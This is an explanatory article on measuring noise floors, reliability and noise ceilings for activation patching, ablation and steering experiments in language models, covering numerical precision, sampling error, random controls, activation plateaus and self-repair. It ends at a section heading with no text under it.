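# Noise Ceilings and Reliability Checks for Causal Interventions on Neural Network Activations

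## What does an intervention on activations measure, and where does its noise come from?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks work, researchers change some of these activations while the network is running and record how the output shifts. The change is called an intervention, and the resulting shift is its effect. If overwriting an activation changes the answer, that activation mattered for that answer on that input, which a correlation alone can't show. But an effect is also a measurement, and measurements are noisy. Whether a shift of 0.3 is meaningful depends on how much it would vary if someone repeated the experiment with other prompts.

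### From text to a logit

Most of these experiments use language models built as transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information over from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer computes

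h = x + attention(x)

x_next = h + MLP(h)

The running vector x is the residual stream. Heads, MLP blocks and the single neurons inside them are the model's components.

The model uses the last vector of the prompt to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

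Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so once the activations are known, a logit is very nearly a sum with one term per component. Each term is the component's activation times how strongly its output points in the token's direction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, computed these terms in eighteen models and found that they largely cancel. The terms pushing away from the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net push towards it. A logit is therefore a small difference between large opposing totals, and knocking out an arbitrary set of components can raise or lower it.

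### Removing, copying and adding

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. No replacement is neutral because, as Oskin points out, a transformer has no value that stands for "no output". Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over prompts and the deviation that the current prompt causes. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

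The choice of replacement value can change the result considerably. Oskin kept a circuit, a small set of components that carry a prediction, and ablated everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The figure for zeros is misleadingly high because they also removed the components that push against the predicted token. When Oskin ablated the circuit and left the rest alone, the replacement value made little difference, and the prediction changed in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases, respectively.

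Patching overwrites an activation with the value it took on another input. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis among the names for closely related techniques. One runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, runs it on a target prompt and records the output, then reruns the target prompt with a chosen activation replaced by the saved one and all later layers recomputed. An advantage of patching over ablation is that the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from a sentence about the Louvre is used to find where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the same sentence is used to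 find where it tracks the language.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a prompt that elicits a behaviour into one that does not shows whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows whether the behaviour needs it. If two components do the same job, restoring either one restores the behaviour, but overwriting only one leaves the behaviour intact. Zhao (2026) therefore warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a failed patch does not prove a component irrelevant. Nor does a successful patch prove that the component is the only cause.

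In steering, researchers add a fixed vector, or direction, to the residual stream, usually one they have linked to a concept, and scale it to strengthen or weaken that concept. Steering needs no source prompt during the run.

### Twelve countries and two scores

Suppose a researcher has twelve prompts of the form "The capital of France is", one per country, with every country and capital a single token. She saves the activation at the country's name in one middle layer of each prompt and patches it into the other eleven. This gives 132 ordered pairs, since France into Japan and Japan into France count separately. For France into Japan, she measures the Paris logit minus the Tokyo logit. Say the unpatched Japan prompt gives Paris 8 and Tokyo 14, a difference of −6, and the patch brings the difference to −1.5. The effect of the patch is this change of 4.5 logits towards Paris.

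Many papers then divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs, which gives normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. "Clean" is the run that shows the behaviour, here the unaltered France prompt, and "corrupted" is the run that receives the patch, here the unaltered Japan prompt. If the Paris logit exceeds the Tokyo logit by 5 on the France prompt, recovery is (−1.5 + 6) / (5 + 6) = 0.41. A recovery of zero means the patch did not change the logit difference on the Japan prompt, and one means the patch raised it to the France prompt's value.

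Two methods papers from 2023 and 2024 recommended the logit difference at a time when practice varied. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to the token vectors with corrupting it by swapping in a similar token, such as another landmark. When they patched MLP layers for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping did. They recommended swapping tokens because noise probably gives the model inputs unlike those it normally receives. They also preferred the logit difference to probability, which can miss components that work against the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) preferred it too, because components add to logits, whereas the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

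Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as found if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean effect. This rule compares a head with other heads, but does not measure how much the head's own effect would change with 500 different prompts.

The recovery formula is still in use. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies it to 160 prompt pairs and also reports the log-probability of each answer. The log-probabilities help because a logit difference doesn't show which of its two terms changed. The −1.5 above could come from Paris rising to 12.5, or from Tokyo falling to 9.5 with Paris unchanged. If only Tokyo fell, the patch may have carried no information about France. Heimersheim and Nanda had warned of this problem. The corrupted run assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model lowers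 that answer's logit and looks like a success. The logit difference also misses any change that shifts both capitals' logits equally or makes a third word the most likely answer.

Normalised recovery hides the size of the effect in logits, and any problem with its denominator, the logit gap, affects the result. An error of 0.1 in the patched run shifts recovery by about 0.01 when the gap is 11 logits, but by 0.5 when the gap is 0.2. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps, keeping 229 of 256 in one task, which steadies the average but also changes the population it describes. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) keeps every value unclipped and checks that no gap is smaller than one millionth, which prevents division by zero but does little to limit the noise from small gaps.

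Dividing one mean by another is more stable than averaging the ratios for each pair. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this, with the mean effect of a reference patch as the denominator. If two pairs have effects of 1 logit each and gaps of 10 and 0.5 logits, their recoveries are 0.1 and 2, which average 1.05, whereas the ratio of the means is 0.19. Either method can give values below zero or above one, when a patch moves the output in the wrong direction or overshoots.

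### Why a nearly deterministic system gives noisy effects

Running the same network twice on the same prompt, with the same machine and settings, gives identical or nearly identical logits. The effect of France on Japan, for one wording and one layer, is therefore practically constant. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed such exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. A connection's effect varied across inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean.

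Most problems start when researchers treat a few exact numbers as a sample from a larger population. They nearly always want to do this, since hardly anyone cares about the result for a single sentence about Japan. Méloux and colleagues define the estimand, the population quantity that a reported figure should estimate, as the mean effect over a whole distribution of prompts and sources.

The **choice of prompts** can change which set of components looks better. In Oskin, a set traced backwards through the model preserved 54% of 28 predictions, while a rival set of the same size preserved 32%. With 150 predictions, the traced set preserved 60% and the rival set 65%.

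The **choice of sources** works the same way. The Japan prompt can receive an activation for France, Peru or any of nine others, and the France activation could have come from a different sentence about France. Picking another source of the same kind adds noise, but picking a different kind changes the estimand. A sentence about the Louvre and the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence test for different things, so averaging won't make their results agree.

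**Finite-precision arithmetic** can shift an effect slightly even when the prompt and the source stay fixed and there is no random sampling. Computers round their sums, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Fast GPU code chooses the order of addition based on the shape of the inputs, so the same prompt can get log-probabilities that differ in the last bit when it runs alone and when it runs in a batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Even greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, gave different results across them, though 32-bit arithmetic brought the variation close to zero. The size of this error in logits limits how small an effect an experiment can detect.

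**Random controls** introduce chance by design. Removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity somewhat, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The reported effect is the difference between the two, so a different random set would give a somewhat different number.

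The last case is **sampled text**, where the outcome is a written answer and the model draws each token at random. The effect is then a difference between two proportions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant context changes a model's answers, estimates the effect on each question from 20 runs with the context and 20 without. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of that difference from chance alone is √(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. More draws reduce this noise. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which studies accuracy gains from further training, uses 64 samples per problem and attributes only 5% to 7% of the variance in a single run's gains to sampling noise.

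### One effect, five parts

Psychologists know this layout of data from groups whose members all rate one another. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, write each rating as an overall mean plus a part for the rater, a part for the person rated and a part for that particular pair. Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, write measurement error as a term of its own. With countries in place of people, the effect of source s on target t is

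effect(s, t) = μ + a(s) + b(t) + c(s, t) + e(s, t)

Here μ is the true mean over all pairs. The source part a(s) is large if activations from the France prompt have a large effect on any target, and the target part b(t) is negative if the Japan prompt responds weakly to any source. The pair part c(s, t) is the effect specific to putting France into Japan. The error e(s, t) includes everything that would change on a repeat. The 4.5 logits might be 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8.

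A single table of 132 effects is not enough to estimate those five numbers. Loncke and colleagues note that with one measurement per pair, the pair part and the error are inseparable. Telling them apart takes at least two measurements per pair. Running the same prompt through a neural network again returns the same number and makes the error look like zero, so the second measurement has to differ in something, such as the wording ("France's capital city is"). What the researcher chooses to vary then determines what "error" means in her study.

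The equation also shows that the 132 effects are not independent. France's source part appears in eleven of them and its target part in eleven others, so confidence intervals have to be computed by resampling countries, not pairs.

### Floor, reliability and ceiling

The noise floor is the size of effect that appears when the intervention does nothing relevant. Rounding can produce such an effect, and so can sampling when there are few prompts or draws. The floor can also be measured with control interventions of equal size on components or directions that should not matter. In the country experiment, patching in a random vector with the same norm as France's activation would give one estimate. A single effect no larger than the floor could be noise or a small real effect.

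Reliability is the share of variance in measured effects that repeats when someone repeats the measurement. It is close to 1 if new wordings give the same pattern of effects over the 132 pairs, and close to 0 if the new pattern is unrelated to the old one. When reliability is very low, a weak correlation between the effects and another variable is no evidence that the two are unrelated. The procedure in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) takes this into account.

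The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that noisy measurements allow. For example, one could predict the 132 effects from how often each country occurs in the training data. Even a predictor that got every true effect right would not predict the measurement error, so under the classical model of measurement its expected correlation with the measured effects could not exceed the square root of their reliability. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* uses this bound.

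The floor, measured in logits, helps judge whether an effect or an average of effects exists, while the ceiling is a correlation that limits how well any theory can explain the differences among many effects. Effects can be far above the floor and still have a low ceiling. Suppose the 132 true effects have a mean of 4 logits and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.3. Almost every true effect is then at least ten times the error's standard deviation. Yet the reliability is only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 and the ceiling is about 0.71, so a theory that correlates at 0.65 with the measured effects is already close to the maximum. Conversely, effects that average zero over the 132 pairs may still differ from pair to pair in a way that repeats almost perfectly, which makes the ceiling high.

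## How small an effect can be detected?

There are three noise floors. The numerical floor comes from rounding, the sampling floor is the standard error of the average effect, and the control floor is the spread of effects from random interventions of the same size and kind as the real one. A researcher has to measure all three, because a low value for one doesn't imply a low value for the others.

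### Rounding

The simplest test is to overwrite an activation with its own value, which should have an effect of exactly zero. Any other result means the code does something unintended, such as converting the activation to a lower-precision number format or running the passes with and without the overwrite in batches of different sizes.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran this test before a study of how language models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint, a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. The model had to explain why it chose that option, and Eftekharizadeh edited one activation to see whether the explanation depended on the hint. An effect of 1 means the edit moved the prediction for the explanation's first word as far as changing the hint itself did. Replacing the activation with itself gave an effect of exactly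 zero, and the smallest effect the study aimed to detect was at least ten thousand times the numerical resolution of this score.

A zero on this test shows that the code works, but it doesn't measure rounding noise. Both passes do the same sums in the same order, so they make the same rounding errors. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, running a text alone twice never changed the model's top token, but running it in a batch of 32 changed it at 320 of 32,640 positions. Measuring the numerical floor requires rerunning the same prompts without any intervention, at another batch size or precision, and recording how much the outcome changes.

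The smallest detectable shift in a logit depends mostly on the number format. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. With m mantissa bits, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 2³ × 2⁻ᵐ apart. The bfloat16 format, which many language models use, has 7 mantissa bits, so its steps in this range are 0.0625. If the Tokyo logit is 14 and a patch raises it by 0.02, bfloat16 still stores 14.

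The paper measured how batching shifts the gap between the two highest logits in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model:

| Format | Mantissa bits | Smallest non-zero shift (logits) | Standard deviation | 99.9th percentile of absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 0.375 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 |

The smallest nonzero shift doubles with each mantissa bit removed, so it is 2³ = 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and 2¹³ = 8,192 times as large in float16 as in float32. The standard deviation also falls about eightfold from bfloat16 to float16, but only about 870-fold from float16 to float32. In the two 16-bit formats, about half of the shifts are exactly zero because the underlying error is smaller than one step and rounds to zero. Float32 has steps fine enough to show the error that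 builds up over many additions.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found nearly the same factor of eight between bfloat16 and float16 in the activations. At the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activation vector by a median of 1.3% of its length in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0% in Qwen3-8B. In float16, the figures were 0.17% and 0.13%. In float32, almost every vector in these two models stayed identical to the last bit. In bfloat16, an edit well below 1% of an activation's length is therefore smaller than the shift that changing the batch size can cause.

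Noise hardly grows with depth in the models Khatri tested, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The median growth factor was 1.01 per layer, and later layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third, so patching a late layer in these models is not much noisier than patching an early one.

Float16 cannot store numbers above 65,504. Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded that limit, so every logit came out as "not a number". Khatri discarded all float16 comparisons involving that model.

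For a single prompt, bfloat16 noise can be as large as an interesting effect. Suppose the researcher with the twelve countries repeats her 132 patches in each of 24 layers, giving 3,168 effects. If she runs the unpatched prompts singly and the patched ones in batches, and her model is as noisy as Qwen2.5-0.5B, rounding alone will shift about three of the effects by more than 0.375 logits. Some of these may be among the largest effects she picks out. Using the same batch size, prompt length and GPU type for both runs removes most of this problem. Eftekharizadeh also computed all differences between logits in float32, which avoids rounding at the last step but can't undo rounding in earlier layers.

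Averaging over identical runs doesn't remove this noise, and finding none at one input shape doesn't rule it out at another. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* found no shift at any of three batch sizes with 512-token texts in bfloat16, but with 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap at about 54% of positions.

Written answers need a separate check, because after one token changes, the model continues from different text. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size made a quarter of the examples diverge by the twentieth generated token, compared with 3.6% in float16 and none in float32. Text can also hide an effect. When Eftekharizadeh edited Qwen3-1.7B, including with random edits, the score of the written explanation was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. This happened because the study used greedy decoding and the edits rarely changed the top token, so a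 zero score doesn't rule out a change in the token probabilities.

### Averages over prompts

Most claims are about an average over prompts, and here the main limit is usually the sampling floor. If the effects on n independent prompts have a standard deviation SD, the standard error of their mean is

SE = SD / √n

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the mean different from zero if it is more than 1.96 standard errors away. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of exceeding the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. This gives

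δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SD / √n

This δ is the minimum detectable effect at 80% power. With a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 and δ is 0.14 logits. Halving the minimum detectable effect to 0.07 takes 400 prompts, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 19,600.

Random rounding noise matters little here. If it has a standard deviation of 0.084 logits and is unrelated to the effects, it raises the total standard deviation from 0.5 to only 0.507. This noise could produce a false finding for one pair of countries, but it almost disappears in an average over 100 prompts.

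The choice of n matters much more. The formula assumes independent items, but the 132 country pairs involve only twelve countries. With n = 132, the minimum detectable effect is 0.12 logits. If most of the variation is between countries, the effective n is closer to 12, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.40 logits.

The calculation is most useful before the experiment, using a standard deviation from a pilot run. Eftekharizadeh fixed the sample size for Qwen3-1.7B before opening the test data. The plan required 154 usable items. One in eight items had dropped out during development, so Eftekharizadeh requested 200, of which 194 were usable.

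### When a null result says little

If the true effect is 0.05 logits, the test with 100 prompts will detect it about 17% of the time, so a null result is likely whether or not the effect exists. The confidence interval is more informative than the test result. For example, if the observed mean is 0.03 logits, the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.13, which counts against an effect of 0.2 but is compatible with one of 0.1.

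Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) faced such a null result in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They studied what further training changes inside Qwen3-1.7B. For each version of the model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of internal features that were most strongly active together, then measured how much two lists differed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). They compared trained models rather than intervening on one, but the same noise problem arises because repeating the training with another random seed also changes the list.

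The method worked on general text. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, moved the list 0.057 to 0.062 away from the original model's list, while four runs with different seeds were only 0.034 to 0.038 apart.

A repeat of the comparison used 500 prompts from the task the model had been trained on, writing calls to software functions. The runs differed so much on these prompts that an effect had to reach 0.0806 to exceed two standard deviations. The shift from fine-tuning on general text, measured against the average difference between runs, had been 0.0254. Fine-tuning was the positive control, a change the method should have detected, but on these prompts its shift was only about one standard deviation from the average difference between runs.

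The same test also found no effect of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues call the test uninformative and draw no conclusion from it, although the result alone could be mistaken for evidence that reinforcement learning leaves the model's internals nearly unchanged on the task it trained for. A rough calculation supports their reading. If the true shift on task prompts were also 0.0254, it would equal 0.63 standard deviations, and a two-standard-deviation rule would detect it about 9% of the time. The shift would have to be about 0.11 for the rule to detect it 80% of the time.

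### Random interventions of the same size

An effect can be clearly different from zero yet no larger than the effect of an arbitrary edit. To measure the control floor, researchers apply several random directions or sets of components to the same prompts and look at the spread of their average effects. If the mean of these effects is not zero, it estimates the general disruption that any edit of that size causes.

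In Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh erased the direction that encodes which option the hint named. The average effect over 194 items was 0.0000, with a 95% interval of about ±0.003, which implies a minimum detectable effect of roughly 0.004. Eftekharizadeh also erased three random directions, drawn to match the natural variation of activations at that point in the network. Their effects were 0.0052, 0.0055 and 0.0030, so two of them exceeded the minimum detectable effect even though they were drawn without using the hint. An effect of 0.005 from erasing the hint direction would therefore have been statistically significant, but no larger than the effects of those two random directions.

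Three draws give only a crude idea of the spread. If the real intervention were one more random draw, it would have the largest effect with probability 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of controls. Beating three controls therefore gives a p-value of 0.25, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05. Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit for training runs. If the original model counts as one more run under the null hypothesis, k runs cannot give a p-value guaranteed to be below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect. They later increased their fine-tuning runs from four to twenty, and the original model was further from each of the twenty than any two of those runs were from each other.

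A control also has to change the activation by as much as the real intervention does, and giving both directions the same length does not ensure this. Erasing a direction v of length one from the activation h removes the part of h that lies along v, which has size |h · v|. If h = (3, 4), erasing (1, 0) removes 3 units, while erasing (0.8, −0.6) removes nothing, because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The second direction would be a useless control for the first, even though both have length one.

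Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of every edit. In the Qwen3-1.7B comparison above, the median ratio of control edit size to real edit size ranged from 0.79 to 1.10, so edit size doesn't explain why the random directions had larger effects. In Qwen3-8B, the random edits were 3.3 to 3.5 times as large as the real ones, which could make the control floor look too high.

The reverse happened in Llama-3.2-1B, the only one of four models to meet the study's preset criterion for a hint-specific effect. The intervention replaced the activation's component along the hint direction with its value under a different hint. This edit was about three times as large as the edits in one kind of control and twelve times as large as those in the other. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass, but warns that the larger edit could explain the larger effect. The warning seems right, and settling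 the question would require a rerun with edits of equal size.

Steering can make the mismatch far worse. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* used steering vectors that were, in one model, 77 times as long as the natural change between two prompts and, in another, 26 times as long. A random vector only as long as the natural change would be far too weak a control in either model.

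Some effects are far above the control floor. In another experiment in the same paper, a model tracked a hidden state through a series of moves, and an intervention edited the model's record of the current state. The next step followed the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other. Random edits with the same number of dimensions produced this result in about 2% of cases.

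### Why the largest floor governs

The claim determines which floors are relevant. A researcher needs only the numerical floor to say that a patch changed the output on one prompt. A claim about prompts in general also requires the sampling floor, and a claim that one component matters more than others of its kind also requires the control floor.

The squares of independent errors add, so the largest error accounts for most of the total. Suppose the numerical error is 0.01 logits, the standard error is 0.05, and the effects of random control interventions have a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined error is √(0.01² + 0.05² + 0.2²) = 0.206. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard error but lower the total only to 0.202. It would be better to find out why the random interventions have such different effects, or to use a smaller edit.

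Averaging over more prompts reduces the effect of rounding errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt. Khatri found no common direction in the shifts caused by changing the batch size, so much of that noise should average out. Adding prompts does not remove an error that shifts the whole comparison in one direction.

Chen and colleagues found such an error in their own results. Rebuilding the same list of feature pairs on a different type of GPU changed it by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as retraining the model with a new seed. On the same type of GPU, the rebuilt lists were identical. In the first version of the paper, many comparisons paired an original model processed on one type with trained models processed on another. For direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the number of runs that could be distinguished from noise rose from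 0 to 2 to 4 out of 4 as training went from 12 to 29 to 60 steps. This looked like an effect of longer training. When everything was processed on one type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the authors withdrew the claim.

Rounding results before analysing them can cause a similar mistake. For another measure of similarity, the paper used values stored to four decimal places. Fifteen comparisons between runs gave only three distinct values, with a standard deviation of 0.000046, less than half of one step in the last digit. Dividing by this standard deviation made the effect of fine-tuning look as large as 30.7 standard deviations. The paper withdrew this figure too, and now gives such scores only where the standard deviation between runs exceeds the rounding step.

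## Why do measured effects level off near the noise floor?

Measured effects often stop shrinking at some small value as an intervention gets weaker, even though a weaker intervention should have a smaller effect. They also often stay near zero as the intervention gets stronger. The statistic, the network, the choice of edit or the outcome measure can cause this.

### Absolute values cannot average to zero

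Many papers report the size of an effect without its sign, as a mean absolute change in logits or a distance between two output vectors. This prevents noise from canceling out when the results are averaged. For example, errors of +0.2 and −0.2 logits average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.2.

Suppose a measured effect X is normally distributed around the true effect μ with standard deviation σ. Its absolute value then has a folded normal distribution, in which the negative part of the bell curve folds over onto the positive part. The mean of |X| is the contribution of the positive values minus that of the negative ones. Write z = μ/σ, φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability:

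positive values: μΦ(z) + σφ(z)

negative values: μΦ(−z) − σφ(z)

E|X| = σ√(2/π) · exp(−μ²/2σ²) + μ[1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)]

With noise of 0.2 logits, this gives:

| True effect | Mean absolute effect | Mean squared effect | Mean square minus σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A true effect of 0.1 logits raises the mean absolute effect by only 0.019, so on a plot it looks almost the same as no effect. At 0.5 logits, the bias is nearly gone.

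More prompts reduce the bias only if the researcher averages the effects before taking the absolute value. With 100 prompts, this lowers the noise in the average to 0.02 and the bias to 0.016. If she takes the absolute value for each prompt and then averages, the bias stays at 0.160 however many prompts she adds.

Recomputing the result with signed means tests whether it is only noise, since noise alone averages to zero. But a component that raises the right answer on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half also averages to zero. Noise-corrected squares keep such effects. If a measurement X has true effect μ and noise variance σ², the mean of X² is μ² + σ², so estimating σ² from repeated measurements and subtracting it leaves μ². Multiplying two independent measurements of the same effect, for example from two wordings of a prompt, also gives μ² on average, without an estimate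 of σ². Some products will be negative, and setting them to zero would bias the average upward again.

When an effect is measured as a distance, noise in every coordinate tends to increase that distance. Noise of 0.01 in each of 1,000 coordinates produces a distance of about 0.01 × √1000 = 0.32, even if no coordinate has a true effect.

### Networks damp small edits

Some flat curves reflect how the model behaves, not measurement noise. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions, keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed right away. The flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau.

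In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks. They used pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activation at that token from the first text's value to the second's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, switched quickly and then stayed close to the second's. The switch was sharper when there were more layers between the edit and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateau, while holding the attention outputs constant changed little. Other pairs gave fairly straight curves, so researchers can't assume a plateau.

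The damping also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far they had to rotate an activation before a late layer changed by more than a set threshold. They compared directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. They summarised the comparison with an exponent p, which equals 2 if a mixture crosses the threshold at the same size as its parts, after adjusting for each part's sensitivity. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean p was 2.03 for random directions and 2.42 for concept directions. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. By their formula, at p = 2.42 an even mixture of two equally sensitive concept directions has to be about 6% larger than either direction alone to cross the threshold.

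These plateaus may be a form of error correction that stops the many features in a network from interfering with one another. They could also reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency of later layers to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones. Whatever the cause, someone measuring a small effect faces the same damping. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) observed it directly by adding a vector to the residual stream and finding that the part of the change along that vector decayed exponentially over later layers.

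In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found no stable regions in randomly initialised models, and the boundaries between regions grew sharper with training and model size. An edit that works in a small model could therefore have little effect in a large one because it stays within a stable region.

Researchers can test for a plateau by increasing the size of an edit until it is at least as large as the natural difference between two prompts' activations, and measuring the change at later layers as well as at the output. If there is a plateau, the change stays small for small edits and then rises steeply. Editing a layer closer to the output should make the curve of change against edit size straighter.

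### Later layers compensate

Removing a component can have a small effect because later components change their own output in response. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single attention heads:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

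Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit. DE is the head's direct effect, the part of that logit that comes directly from the head's output. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In experiments that removed attention heads, self-repair made up for only part of a head's lost contribution on average, and the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the prediction improved without the head. Possibly 30% of self-repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to reduce that length, so the divisor is smaller and the remaining logits are larger.

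The best-known case involves prompts in which John gives a drink to Mary and the model has to supply her name. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small help write the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the correct name's margin over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

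Gong and colleagues test for this with a method they call conditional co-ablation. They measure the effect of ablating each candidate head with the three main heads in place and again with them removed, then look for effects that grow. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so general disruption does not explain the result.

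Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the backups are dormant before ablation. They gradually varied the signal in one or two important neurons in four models that judged statements true or false. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, and −1 is its activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded almost linearly to the dose, and 52 of these counteracted the signal. Many already pushed against the model's verdict before any intervention, so weakening the signal only reduced that push. Whether or not the backups are dormant, a component's ablation effect understates its contribution.

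The straight line holds between +1 and −1, and beyond −1 the response saturates. This matters because ordinary ablations don't control the dose. If a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, replacing it with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Zero ablation gives a dose of 0 when the two activations are 3 and −3, which removes exactly the difference between the two answers. When the activations are 3 and 2, the dose is −5, which is far into the range where the response has levelled off. Mean ablation has the same problem whenever the two activations are close together, even if its average dose is near zero.

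### The edit misses part of the signal

A network can carry the same information in several places, so editing one of them may change little even if no later component compensates. In the models where two neurons carried the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that changing both moved more of the downstream components than changing either alone. At low doses, the joint response exceeded the sum of the separate ones because an unchanged neuron still carried its share of the signal. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes another case, in which removing one direction left all 42 answers intact but removing ten left only 6.

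Researchers can test whether a narrow edit missed part of the signal by adding directions, layers or token positions and comparing the result with a random edit of the same width. If the effect appears only with the wider edit, and the random edit does little, the narrow edit missed part of the signal.

An edit can also miss its target because of a programming error. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined code meant to zero one attention head in GPT-2 small. It instead zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed all twelve heads together. Across 144 heads, the resulting effects correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

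### The outcome measure has no room to move

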